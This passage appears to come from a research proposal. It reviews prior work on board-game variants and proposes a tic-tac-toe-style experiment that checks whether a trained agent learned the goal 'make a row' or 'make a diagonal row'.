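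Researchers have changed the rules of board games, but there seems to be no study that changes the winning condition to find out which goal a network has learned. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of Othello and variants of it, such as one where trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. The variants change which moves are legal and what those moves do, but the networks are still trained only to predict legal moves. *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games* (2024) includes games with new winning conditions, such as counting only diagonal rows or making a row of five lose, but it studied how people reason, not networks.

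Both goals have to fit the training games. Changing the winning condition only at test would not be enough, because an agent can't see a new rule on the board the way it can see that a coin has moved, and it would have no reason to stop playing for the old one. In a game where three in a row wins, for example, a designer could colour the squares like a chessboard and block all those of one colour, choosing the colour at random for each game. Every possible row would then be diagonal, so "make a row" and "make a diagonal row" would earn the same reward. On an open test board, the agent could also win with a horizontal or vertical row. A solver could find positions where only a horizontal or vertical row wins, and matching positions where only a diagonal row wins would show whether the agent could still play competently on the open board.
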